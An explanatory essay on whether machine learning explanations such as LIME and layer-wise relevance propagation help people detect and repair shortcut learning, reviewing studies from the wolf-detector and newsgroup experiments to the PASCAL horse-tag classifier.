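# Do explanations help people make better decisions with machine learning models?

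## The claim that explanation and human inspection lower a model's error

Interpretable machine learning, or explainable AI, is the study of how to show people why a machine learning model produces its outputs. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. People use these models to read X-rays, score loan applications and filter messages. Many accurate models are deep neural networks, which pass an input through a long series of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. Nobody can tell by reading those numbers why one patient got the result "healthy" and another did not.

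An explanation is any information, beyond the prediction and the model's confidence in it, that purports to show why the model made that prediction. Advocates hope explanations will serve many purposes, including scientific discovery and legal accountability. They also hope explanations will reduce error. They argue that a person who can see why a model made a prediction can check it, and that this checking lowers the error rate below what the data and the model achieve by themselves.

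### What a held-out test measures

Developers build a model from examples, each with an input (such as a photograph) and a label that gives the right answer. They train the model on most of the examples, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's numbers until its answers fit the labels well. Then they run the model on the remaining examples and count its mistakes. This is called a held-out test, and it can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training examples.

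What developers would like to know is the generalisation error, the model's expected error on new cases from the setting where people will use it. Write f(x) for the model's answer to input x, y for the right answer, and ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where the expectation E runs over cases (x, y) from the setting of use. With this loss, R(f) is the probability that the model gets the next case wrong. Nobody has the future cases, so the held-out test puts an average over m collected examples in place of the expectation:

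R_test(f) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The m examples come from the same collection as the training data, so the average estimates the error on cases like those collected. It is a good estimate of R(f) only if those cases resemble the ones the model will be used on.

An invented case shows what can go wrong. A fruit packer wants a camera to pick out bruised apples, and an assistant photographs 10,000 apples, half of them bruised. The bruised ones mostly lie on blue trays, because the reject bench happens to have blue trays, and the sound ones mostly lie on white trays. Tray colour matches the label in 96% of the photographs. The developer trains two models on 8,000 photographs and holds out 2,000 at random. Model A has learned to use tray colour and nothing else. Model B uses the skin of the fruit and is right 92% of the time, whatever the tray. In the packing hall every apple travels on a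 white belt, so Model A answers "sound" every time. If half the apples there are bruised too, the results look like this:

| | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on held-out photographs | Accuracy in the packing hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (tray colour) | 96% | 96% | 50% |
| Model B (skin of the fruit) | 92% | 92% | 92% |

The useless model ranks first on the held-out test. A larger test would not help, because it would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. Increasing the number of held-out photographs from 2,000 to 200,000 would reduce the standard error of Model A's score from about 0.4 percentage points to about 0.04.

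Tray colour is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not in the setting of use. Researchers often name the problem after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that a commission of experts appeared to confirm the horse's ability, but Hans failed when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst arranged for questioners who did not know the answer. Hans had been reading cues in the questioner's posture, and his correct answers did not reveal this.

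Pfungst explained the horse's behaviour by changing the test. The fruit packer could likewise test Model A on 200 photographs from the white belt, which would reveal its failure within an hour without anyone needing to know the cause. Such testing is a serious alternative to explanation when someone can obtain labelled cases from the setting of use or can guess which feature to vary. Explanations are most useful when those cases are scarce or when nobody has thought of the shortcut the model uses.

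### The claim as Samek and Müller taught it

*Tutorial on Interpretable Machine Learning* (Samek and Müller, 2017), a set of slides from the German Conference on Pattern Recognition, briefly makes the argument that explanation lowers a model's error. It gives five reasons for wanting interpretability. The first is to verify that a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) works as expected, with the examples of a self-driving car that crashes and a diagnosis system that gets a patient's disease wrong. The others are to improve the classifier, learn from it, serve the sciences, and comply with legislation. Under improvement, a slide contrasts "Generalization error" with "Generalization error + human experience".

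The slide has no formula, but the natural reading of its plus sign is that explanations let a developer use what people already know about the subject as well as the model's test score. The sign cannot mean ordinary addition, since human experience is not an amount of error. Read this way, the claim is coherent. The fruit packer knows that trays do not bruise apples. That fact is not in the 10,000 photographs, so a model cannot learn it by training on them. A person who sees that Model A depends on the tray can use that fact to reject the model despite its better test score, and so cut the error in the packing hall from 50% to 8%.

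The tutorial also compared two real models with nearly equal scores. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups, a neural network sorted 80.19% of the test messages correctly by topic, and a simpler model based on word counts sorted 80.10%. Explanations suggested that the two models used different strategies. According to Samek's talk *Making Deep Neural Networks Transparent*, the network relies on words whose meaning fits the topic, while the simpler model relies on statistical patterns of words. The slides give no error rates on messages from another source, where a difference in generalisation error would show, so the comparison does not establish that the network is the better choice.

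Samek, Müller and their co-authors made this argument repeatedly, with different emphases. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) treated interpretation as part of validation, because developers should make sure that high measured accuracy does not come from artifacts in the data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) also put verification first, followed by improvement, on the grounds that finding a system's weaknesses is the first step towards improving it. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) made the strongest claim, that in the extreme case explaining a single test image can reveal a classifier's misbehaviour, whereas ordinary evaluation needs a large test set. Its main example was a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright mark.

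In 2017, using interpretability to improve models was still a hope. The tutorial's summary lists how to do it as a question and refers the audience to an upcoming workshop titled "Now what?".

European Union law relies on the same assumption. *Article 13* of the AI Act requires that organisations using high-risk systems can interpret the output, and *Article 14* requires that human overseers can also stay alert to over-reliance and override the system. *Article 86* gives people whom certain decisions seriously affect a right to clear and meaningful explanations. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify those systems, together with Articles 13 and 14, until 2 December 2027 (2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I).

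### Right answers and acceptable grounds

"Verifying a prediction" can mean establishing that the answer is right or that the model reached it on acceptable grounds. An explanation bears directly only on the grounds. For example, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) recommends a closer look at a prediction of "healthy" to verify that it is associated with relevant clinical information instead of a feature that happens to correlate with health in the dataset. A verified prediction is therefore one that a person has checked with the help of an explanation and found to rest on acceptable grounds.

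A prediction made for a good reason can still be wrong. Suppose Model B marks an apple as bruised and the explanation highlights a brown patch on the skin. A brown patch is a good reason to call an apple bruised, but this one may be a harmless natural blemish. If it is, an inspector who accepts the prediction because the reason is good will accept a mistake.

The reverse also happens, and more often. Model A is right about 96% of the collected photographs, but always for bad reasons. An inspector who notices this might ignore its answers and judge every apple by eye, with 85% accuracy. That would raise accuracy from 50% to 85% in the packing hall but lower it from 96% to 85% on the held-out photographs. The choice of test cases can therefore determine an experiment's result before any participant has seen an explanation. An experiment will record good inspection as harm if it uses held-out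 data that still contains the shortcut, and as a large benefit if it uses data without the shortcut.

### Kinds of explanation

Researchers have put very different things in front of people under the name of explanation:

- An attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the prediction. The reader sees a heat map on an image, or highlighted words in a text.
- A transparent model is simple enough for a person to read its whole calculation, such as a short linear formula.
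- A written rationale gives reasons in sentences, which a language model or a person composes.
- An explanation by example shows training cases that are representative or that influenced the model.
- A prototype is an artificial input that a computer constructs to draw the strongest response for a category, for instance the model's typical "car".
- A summary of behaviour groups many heat maps into clusters, so that each cluster stands for one strategy of the model.

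Attributions dominate the early literature, and there are several ways to compute them. The simplest, occlusion, covers one patch of the image, runs the model again, and scores the patch by how much the output drops. Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel by the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to it, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, which measures how much a tiny change to that pixel would change the output. LIME samples many variations of the input, fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for them, and uses the formula's weights as the scores.

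Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Samek and Müller helped to develop, starts from the output and works backwards. It divides each unit's score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their activations and connection weights. Apart from the effect of a small term that prevents division by zero, the total score stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores of all the pixels add up to the output, Σ Rᵢ = f(x).

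### Where the argument can fail

An explanation can lower error only if it is faithful to the model, the person recognises bad grounds and then acts on what they recognised, and the action removes more error than it adds. Losses at each step compound. If explanations showed 80% of the flaws that exist, people recognised 80% of the flaws shown, and they acted on 80% of those they recognised, about half the flaws (0.8³ = 0.51) would lead to any action.

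Method developers have studied faithfulness most, but a correctly calculated explanation can still mislead. Samek, Wiegand and Müller describe a photograph of a rooster partly behind yellow flowers. Relevance propagation highlights the red comb and wattle. Sensitivity analysis highlights the flowers, because changing those pixels could uncover more of the rooster and raise the score. Both maps are true of the model, but the first shows which pixels supported the prediction and the second shows where a change would affect the score. A reader who confuses the two will wrongly suspect that the model recognizes the rooster by the flowers. In deep networks, the derivative behind a sensitivity map can also be noisy. Samek, Montavon and colleagues describe a network processing consecutive video frames of a man lifting a barbell, where the derivative changes much faster than the prediction does.

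The usual test of faithfulness is to remove parts of the input, highest-scoring first, and measure how fast the model's output falls. Samek, Wiegand and Müller replaced small patches of 5,040 photographs with random values, and deleted words from 4,154 newsgroup messages. In both cases, performance fell faster when they removed inputs in the order given by relevance propagation than in the order given by sensitivity analysis, which is decent evidence that relevance propagation is better at finding influential inputs. No person takes part in such a test, so it doesn't show whether people can use the maps. The technical question is also still open. *Feature salience* (2026) argues, in the words of its full title, that salience and "not task-informativeness" drives model explanations. If so, an explanation could highlight a conspicuous mark on an image whether or not the mark helps the model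 with its task.

The founding papers mostly assume that people will recognise when a model's prediction rests on bad grounds. Samek, Wiegand and Müller write that a doctor "would immediately recognize" the error of a model that had learned to rate asthma patients as low-risk in pneumonia. That is easy to accept in this example, but the reader must first understand the features shown. Samek, Montavon and colleagues make this condition explicit with a model that predicts the strength of concrete. Anyone can make sense of "cement", "water" and "age", but "blast furnace slag" may need an expert. A heat map on a medical scan is harder still to interpret, because it shows only where the model found its evidence, and the viewer must work out what that evidence was.

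One of the advocates' own reasons raises a deeper difficulty. The tutorial's third reason is that people can learn from the machine, and its example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that the professional Fan Hui said was not a human move. The move decided the game, but someone vetting AlphaGo's choices for acceptable grounds might well have vetoed it. A person can't tell whether a model's grounds are a shortcut or a discovery just from how strange they seem.

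A person who recognises the flaw may still let the prediction stand, for lack of time or because the model has usually been right, and a developer may have no obvious way to repair the model. Repairs can also fail or do damage. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) tested a repair in which explanations guide the removal of a watermark from training images before retraining. Instead of a human inspector, the experimenters used a mask that marks exactly where the watermark lies. Even with this exact information, models retrained using four rival explanation methods did no better than the unrepaired one on horizontal and dotted watermarks.

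Removing a feature is most likely to do harm when the feature is partly a shortcut and partly sound evidence. Samek and Müller point out that a boat detector that relies on water will miss a boat on a trailer. But most boats are on water, so forbidding the model to use water would help it detect boats on trailers and might make it miss more boats at sea. The only way to know whether the change was worth making is to count both the boats gained and the boats lost.

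### Inspecting a model and checking a case

People use explanations to judge, select or repair a model as a whole, and also to decide whether to accept a single prediction, such as one about a patient or a loan. Advocates of explanations tend to treat success at one of these tasks as success at the other.

An inspector can take a week over a model, look at hundreds of explanations and call in a specialist, and a single discovery helps in every later case. The inspector needs to know that trays are irrelevant, but not the right answer to any particular case. A doctor who checks predictions one at a time has minutes or seconds and must be right about the patient at hand. Knowing that a model sometimes uses a shortcut helps the doctor only if the explanation shows when it has done so and the doctor can then supply a better answer.

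Evidence of success is easiest to find for inspection. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that audits with explanations have repeatedly uncovered non-obvious failures in highly accurate models, including medical ones. These findings show that inspection can work, but not how often it does, because they leave out the flaws that auditors missed.

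### Counting the gains and losses

For case-by-case checking, simple arithmetic shows what an explanation has to achieve. Let a be the model's accuracy. Let the agreement rate g be the share of the model's correct predictions that people accept, and the recovery rate r the share of its wrong predictions that people replace with the right answer. If each case has one right answer, person and model together can reach it in two ways. The model is right and the person agrees, or the model is wrong and the person puts it right. So

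joint accuracy = a·g + (1 − a)·r.

Someone who accepts everything has g = 1 and r = 0, and scores exactly a. To do better than the model alone, the person must gain more from recovery than they lose through disagreement:

(1 − a)·r > a·(1 − g).

Suppose a model with accuracy a = 0.9 makes 1,000 predictions, so that 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Each percentage point of agreement lost on the correct predictions removes nine right answers, while each point of recovery on the wrong ones adds only one, so a reviewer needs nine points of recovery to offset one point of lost agreement. A careful reviewer who rejects only 5% of the correct predictions and fixes 30% of the wrong ones ends with 855 + 30 = 885 right answers, 15 fewer than the model alone.

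The exchange rate is a/(1 − a), and it climbs steeply as models improve:

| Model accuracy | Points of recovery needed per point of agreement lost | Largest loss of agreement that perfect recovery could repay |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 43 points |
| 80% | 4 | 25 points |
| 90% | 9 | 11 points |
| 95% | 19 | 5 points |
| 99% | 99 | 1 point |

Samek and Müller opened their tutorial with the falling error of image classifiers, from 16.4% for AlexNet to 3.57% for its successor ResNet. For every 1% of a model's correct answers that a reviewer wrongly rejects, the reviewer would have to correct about 5% of the model's errors to break even at AlexNet's error rate, and about 27% at ResNet's. The formula counts all mistakes equally. Where a missed tumour is far worse than a false alarm, a reviewer who lowers joint accuracy may still be worth having, and the calculation has to weight the two kinds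 of error separately.

Overreliance means accepting a wrong prediction. When there are only two possible answers, the rate of overreliance among wrong predictions is 1 − r, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. With more than two answers, a person may reject a wrong prediction and choose another wrong answer, which is not overreliance but still leaves the final answer wrong.

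Complementary performance means that a person and a model together do better than either alone. This is a much harder standard than helping the person. If doctors alone are 80% accurate, the model alone is 90% accurate, and the two together are 87% accurate, the model has helped the doctors, but patients would have been better off with the model's answers alone.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the explanation, since seeing the prediction alone already changes what people do. To isolate it, an experiment needs a prediction-only group, which sees the model's prediction without an explanation. Even then, joint accuracy can rise because explanations make people more willing to accept whatever the model predicts. Suppose the model is 90% accurate. If the prediction-only group has g = 0.94 and r = 0.25, its joint accuracy is 87.1%. If the group with explanations has g = 0.98 and r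 = 0.15, its joint accuracy is 89.7%, which is 2.6 points higher even though this group caught fewer of the model's mistakes.

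## Crowd workers clean a text classifier and students inspect a wolf detector

The calculations above apply to people who check predictions one at a time. The other use of explanations is to inspect a whole model, and *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reported an early direct test of it. The paper introduced the attribution method LIME and tested it in three experiments with people. Crowd workers chose between two text classifiers, crowd workers repaired the worse of the two, and graduate students looked for the flaw in an image classifier.

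### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME needs only the model's outputs and no access to its inner workings. To explain one prediction about a text, the program

1. makes many variants of the text by deleting words at random;
2. runs the model on each variant and records the probability it gives to the category in question;
3. weights each variant by its closeness to the original text;
4. fits a linear formula with at most K words to the recorded probabilities, so that close variants count most.

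For images, the program greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

Write x for the original input, z for a variant, z′ for the string of ones and zeros that records which words the variant keeps, f for the model and g for the simple formula. LIME looks for the explanation

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ],

where

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² and π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

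L is the formula's squared error over the variants, with each variant's error weighted by π_x(z). This weight shrinks as the distance D between variant and original grows, and σ sets how fast. Ω penalises complexity, and for text it is zero up to K words and infinite beyond that. An exact search would take too long, so LIME first selects K words with Lasso, a regression method that pushes the weights of less useful words to zero, and then fits the weights of the selected words by least squares.

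Take an invented message, "Posting about God", and a classifier that gives it a 76% probability of coming from an atheism newsgroup and not a Christian one. Suppose that each deleted word halves a variant's weight, and that deleting "about" never changes the output. Four of the eight possible variants keep "about":

| Words kept | Model's probability of "atheism" | Weight | Value of the fitted formula |
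|---|---|---|---|
| Posting, about, God | 0.76 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Posting, about | 0.93 | 1/2 | 0.95 |
| about, God | 0.13 | 1/2 | 0.15 |
| about | 0.39 | 1/4 | 0.35 |

The other four variants have the same outputs and half the weight. The best-fitting formula is 0.35 + 0.60 for "Posting" − 0.20 for "God", and "about" gets zero. Because the weighting favours accuracy near the original message, the formula is off by only 0.01 there, compared with 0.04 on the variant that lacks both important words. With K = 2, the reader sees that "Posting" moved the prediction towards atheism and "God" moved it slightly the other way. Readers don't need to know anything about machine learning to see that "Posting" is a bad reason to predict atheism.

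Ribeiro and colleagues used real data with this flaw, the atheism and Christianity messages from 20 Newsgroups. "Posting", a word from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

To check that LIME finds the words a model really uses, its developers ran it on simple models whose important words they already knew, with at most ten behind each prediction. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) gave it a harder test, using artificial data in which different features mattered in different regions. LIME did less well there, often picking features that mattered across the whole dataset and missing the ones that mattered near the case being explained. In one region, it recovered the right features when it sampled variants ten times closer to the case.

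Zhang and colleagues also ran LIME 100 times on single newsgroup messages. In the atheism task, the selected words varied from run to run, and many of the frequent ones were uninformative. LIME may have chosen these words wrongly, or it may have correctly reported a bad classifier, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Their judgement of which words are informative is also questionable. In a cryptography task, they accepted "sternlight" and "netcom" as relevant, but Sternlight is a surname and Netcom was an internet provider, so a stricter inspector would have flagged both.

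### Choosing which explanations to show

Nobody will read thousands of explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure, submodular pick, that chooses B of them. It starts from a table W with a row for each text and a column for each word, where W_ij is the absolute size of word j's weight in the explanation of text i. The importance of a word is I_j = √(Σᵢ W_ij), and the coverage of a set of texts V is

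c(V) = the sum of I_j over all words that appear in at least one explanation in V.

The procedure repeatedly adds the text that raises coverage most until it has B texts. Once the set includes a message that the model classified by the word "Posting", a second such message adds nothing for that word. Coverage is submodular, meaning that each further text adds less the more texts the set already holds. For such functions, this greedy method is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The formula gives more importance to common flaws, so the procedure may never show a shortcut that affects only a handful of texts.

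### Choosing between two newsgroup classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original newsgroup messages and another on a version from which they had removed by hand many of the features that would not generalise. To test both classifiers on other text, they collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. The original classifier scored 94.0% on held-out newsgroup messages but 57.3% on the web pages, where guessing gives 50%. The cleaned classifier scored 88.6% on the held-out messages and 69.0% on the web pages. A developer choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

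Each version of the experiment had 100 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. They saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six messages, with six highlighted words each, and said which classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Participants were good at picking the cleaned classifier in every version, and best when the explanations came from LIME and the messages from submodular pick. A cruder explanation method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction flips, also worked, so the result does not depend on LIME.

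Whether the cleaned classifier has "lower error" depends on which texts it will sort. Cleaning lowers accuracy by 5.4 points on newsgroup messages and raises it by 11.7 on web pages, so on a mixture of the two, the cleaned classifier is more accurate only if more than about 32% of the texts are web pages. For sorting more messages from the same newsgroups, the original classifier, which relied on "Posting", is the better choice.

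The workers chose well without a sample of labelled web pages. Even a small sample would have been enough to make the choice, just as photographs from the white belt would have been for the fruit packer.

### Cleaning the worse classifier

In the repair experiment, each worker saw ten messages with ten highlighted words and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The experimenters then retrained the classifier without those words. Ten workers produced ten classifiers in the first round. Five workers cleaned each of these in the second round, which produced 50 classifiers, and five more cleaned each of those in the third, which produced 250. The workers did not know that the web pages existed.

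Average accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds, and rose more when the messages were chosen by submodular pick rather than at random. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so a chain of three workers produced a better classifier in just under 11 minutes. With submodular pick, a chain deleted about 200 words. At least half of the workers agreed on 174 of them, and all agreed on 68.

This experiment directly supports the plus sign on Samek and Müller's slide. The workers knew something that was not in the training data, and adding it lowered the error in a new setting. The experiment is weaker evidence that they needed the explanations, because no group of workers cleaned the classifier without them. People who had only the raw messages, or a list of the most frequent words, might also have deleted "Posting" and "Host". Ribeiro and colleagues respond indirectly by citing other researchers'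 earlier study, in which participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and did not notice its serious problems. But those participants had a different task.

The flaw was also easy to repair. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reports the objection that such experiments often use obvious artifacts, which a program could remove beforehand by deleting punctuation and blacking out names. Removing the headers would not have been enough here, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often, but blacking out names would have removed many of those too.

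### The wolf detector

For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority vote whether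 each student had named snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is large, and a heat map that leaves only snow visible is a plausible cause. But every student saw the photographs first without explanations and then with them, so some of the rise may have come from looking again and answering the same questions a second time. A control group that looked twice without explanations would have shown how much. The two mistakes were also a strong hint, since 12 students had thought of snow from them alone.

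The fall in trust is harder to interpret, because the students never saw a good classifier. Their trust could have fallen just as much if a second round of questions made them suspicious of any model, sound or not. Nobody repaired the detector either, so the experiment measured insight and trust but not error. The flaw was also easy to spot, because the misleading cue filled half the picture. Later experiments that plant flaws without telling participants are a harder test.

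### A comparison with people who only label

A year before the LIME paper, *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) reported a study with the kind of control group that the word-deletion experiment lacked. Its 77 participants had 30 minutes to improve a program that sorted newsgroup messages into hockey and baseball. The program started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. The 40 people in the explanation group saw which words drove each prediction, and could add words, remove them or change their importance. The 37 in the control group could only label messages.

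The explanation group ended with better classifiers, which had an average F1 of 0.85, against 0.77 for the control group. F1 combines the share of a category's predictions that are right with the share of its members that the model identifies, and a perfect score is 1. The explanation group also understood the program better, scoring 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how it worked, against 10.4 for the control group.

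The program used a short list of words, ten at the start. When Kulesza and colleagues later rebuilt the classifiers with every word in the labelled messages, the order reversed, with the control group reaching 0.94 and the explanation group 0.87. The control group had labelled 182 messages on average and the explanation group only 47, because the explanation group spent its time on words. For the same number of actions the explanation group never did worse, so explanations made each action more effective. But the control group produced the best classifiers in the half hour because it labelled so many more messages.

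Two features of the design limit the comparison. The explanation group had editing tools as well as explanations, so the study doesn't show which of them helped. The test messages also came from the same newsgroups as the training messages. This favours labelling, because adding labels from a collection that contains a shortcut doesn't remove the shortcut, but the shortcut still works on test messages from the same source.

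### Why editing by hand can backfire

The most discouraging result comes from *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019), which combined experiments on people with simulations. Users chose the words that a classifier used to sort texts by sentiment. On average, their changes did not improve the classifier, and they could make it generalise worse by overfitting, which means fitting accidental patterns in the training data.

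Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, describe how this can happen. Suppose "Tuesday" appears by chance in several positive reviews. A user who notices this may tell the program that "Tuesday" is relevant. The program treats the answer as independent knowledge, although it came from the same reviews, and so counts the evidence twice. They corrected for this with a statistical model of how users form their answers, which improved predictions of sentiment in a study with 48 participants.

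People can also delete good evidence because it looks odd. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested people on words that predicted sentiment in an unintuitive direction. "Problems" predicted positive sentiment, presumably because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. Without further help, participants guessed the direction correctly 50% of the time, and they both guessed it correctly and said the model should treat the word as strong evidence in only 25% of cases, neither of which is better than chance. The words were deliberately a worst case, and participants did much better once they saw how often each word occurred in positive and negative texts. Crowd workers who are shown only a list of highlighted words to delete don't have those counts.

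### Switching off parts of a neural network

The crowd workers in the LIME study cleaned a classifier that works on single words. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) extended the idea to convolutional networks. The networks in the study scan a text for short phrases and summarise it in 30 numbers, called features, before classifying it. FIND uses layer-wise relevance propagation to collect the phrases that activate each feature and shows them as a word cloud. Ten crowd workers say which category the cloud suggests. If the majority disagrees with how the network uses the feature, FIND switches the feature off and retrains the final step.

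They repeated the religion test, with the same web pages, and added a test on product reviews, where they trained on reviews of clothing and tested on other products. Set beside the two classifiers of Ribeiro and colleagues, the results follow one pattern:

| Change to the model | Score on its own held-out data | Score on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues' hand-cleaned classifier (accuracy) | 94.0% → 88.6% | 57.3% → 69.0% (web pages) |
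| FIND, religion (F1) | 0.853 → 0.828 | 0.731 → 0.799 (web pages) |
| FIND, clothing reviews (F1) | 0.862 → 0.856 | 0.695 → 0.701 (music); 0.793 → 0.797 (mixed products) |

The gain on the religion pages held up with a different model, a different kind of explanation and new workers. On the reviews, where the training data had no obvious artifact, the gain was smaller, at less than one hundredth. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues attribute this to most of the network's features already being relevant.

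They also tried to reduce gender bias, with mixed results. In a network that sorted biographies into surgeons and nurses, the gap in false positives between the genders fell from 0.250 to 0.163 after the crowd's votes, while F1 fell slightly, from 0.950 to 0.934. In a network that detected abusive messages, the same gap grew from 0.232 to 0.303. Many of its features mixed abuse with words for women, and the workers kept them because they indicated abuse. A single annotator told to switch off every feature that involved gender words reduced the gap to 0.205, but F1 fell from 0.783 to 0.743.

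The method depends on the word clouds representing the features accurately. In another type of network, which reads text in both directions, switching off the features people had rated as middling hurt the classifier more than switching off those they had rated best. This is most likely because the clouds did not show what those features responded to.

### Whether the gains held

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed the field in 2021 and found 15 studies that used explanations to repair language models. Five used the 20 Newsgroups dataset, and four simulated the feedback instead of collecting it from people. Most compared a model only with its earlier version or with variants of the same system. The reviewers noted that feedback improves a model only slightly when it is already reasonably good, and that they had not seen the approach widely used.

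Users' impressions of a model's accuracy can't replace a test on new data. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people gave feedback on a text classifier, in some conditions by correcting its list of relevant words. Participants thought the classifier's accuracy rose over time, but the experimenters had kept it constant. In a similar experiment with images, participants thought the accuracy was falling, though it was also constant.

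The largest recent gain comes from a method called SHIFT, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). The researchers trained a classifier on biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the profession perfectly. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier was 61.9% accurate. They then used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activity as features that are easier to name, and found 67 features that contributed to the classifier's answers. They read examples of each, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession and switched those off. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after retraining on the original biased data. A classifier trained on balanced data, which was the target for the repair, scored 93.0%.

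The developers chose the 55 features without any balanced labelled data, and their selection worked as well as one made by a procedure that used such data to pick 55 features. But they had built the flaw themselves, gender was the obvious thing to look for, and no outsider tried the same task. *SAEBench* (2025) later turned SHIFT into a benchmark in which a program, rather than a person, selects the features. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) had other people mark spurious concepts in image classifiers, but only in six sessions with computer science graduate students.

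## Experts find and repair flaws in a horse classifier and a pneumonia model

The experimenters in the wolf study deliberately built the flaw that the students examined. Two better-known flaws were unplanned. An image classifier recognised some horses by a line of text in the corner of the photograph, and models of pneumonia risk treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk of death. Experts found both flaws by looking at how models reached their answers. Later researchers tried to use such findings to repair models.

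### The horse classifier

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers on 20 categories, such as boats, sheep and horses. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) examined a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, both trained on PASCAL photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises the texture of many small image patches in one long list of numbers, then applies a linear formula to the list. They scored both classifiers by average precision, which reaches 100% when a classifier ranks every picture of a category above every other picture. The network scored 74% on sheep, against 50% for the Fisher vector classifier, but the two were nearly level on horses, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

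In heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, the network's relevance scores fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell mostly on the bottom left corner, where a small tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

Relevance propagation passes the model's output back one layer at a time. Write aᵢ for the activity of unit i, wᵢⱼ for the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and zᵢⱼ = aᵢ·wᵢⱼ for its contribution to unit j. If unit j has the score Rⱼ, then unit i gets

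Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Suppose a toy horse detector has two inputs, "tag" and "mane", both equal to 1. They feed two intermediate units, A = 3·tag + 1·mane = 4 and B = 1·tag + 1·mane = 2, and the output is 2A + B = 10. Of that output, 8 came through A and 2 through B, so these are the scores of A and B. The rule then splits them:

| | Share of A's score | Share of B's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
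| Tag | 3/4 of 8 = 6 | 1/2 of 2 = 1 | 7 |
| Mane | 1/4 of 8 = 2 | 1/2 of 2 = 1 | 3 |

The totals add up to the output, and the tag accounts for 70% of it.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives +5.1 and −5.0, the sum is 0.1, and the two fractions are 51 and −50. A common fix is to add a constant ε to the size of the sum. With ε = 1, the fractions shrink to about 4.6 and −4.5, but the scores no longer add up to the output. Bach and colleagues found that this version gave the best heat maps for the Fisher vector classifier.

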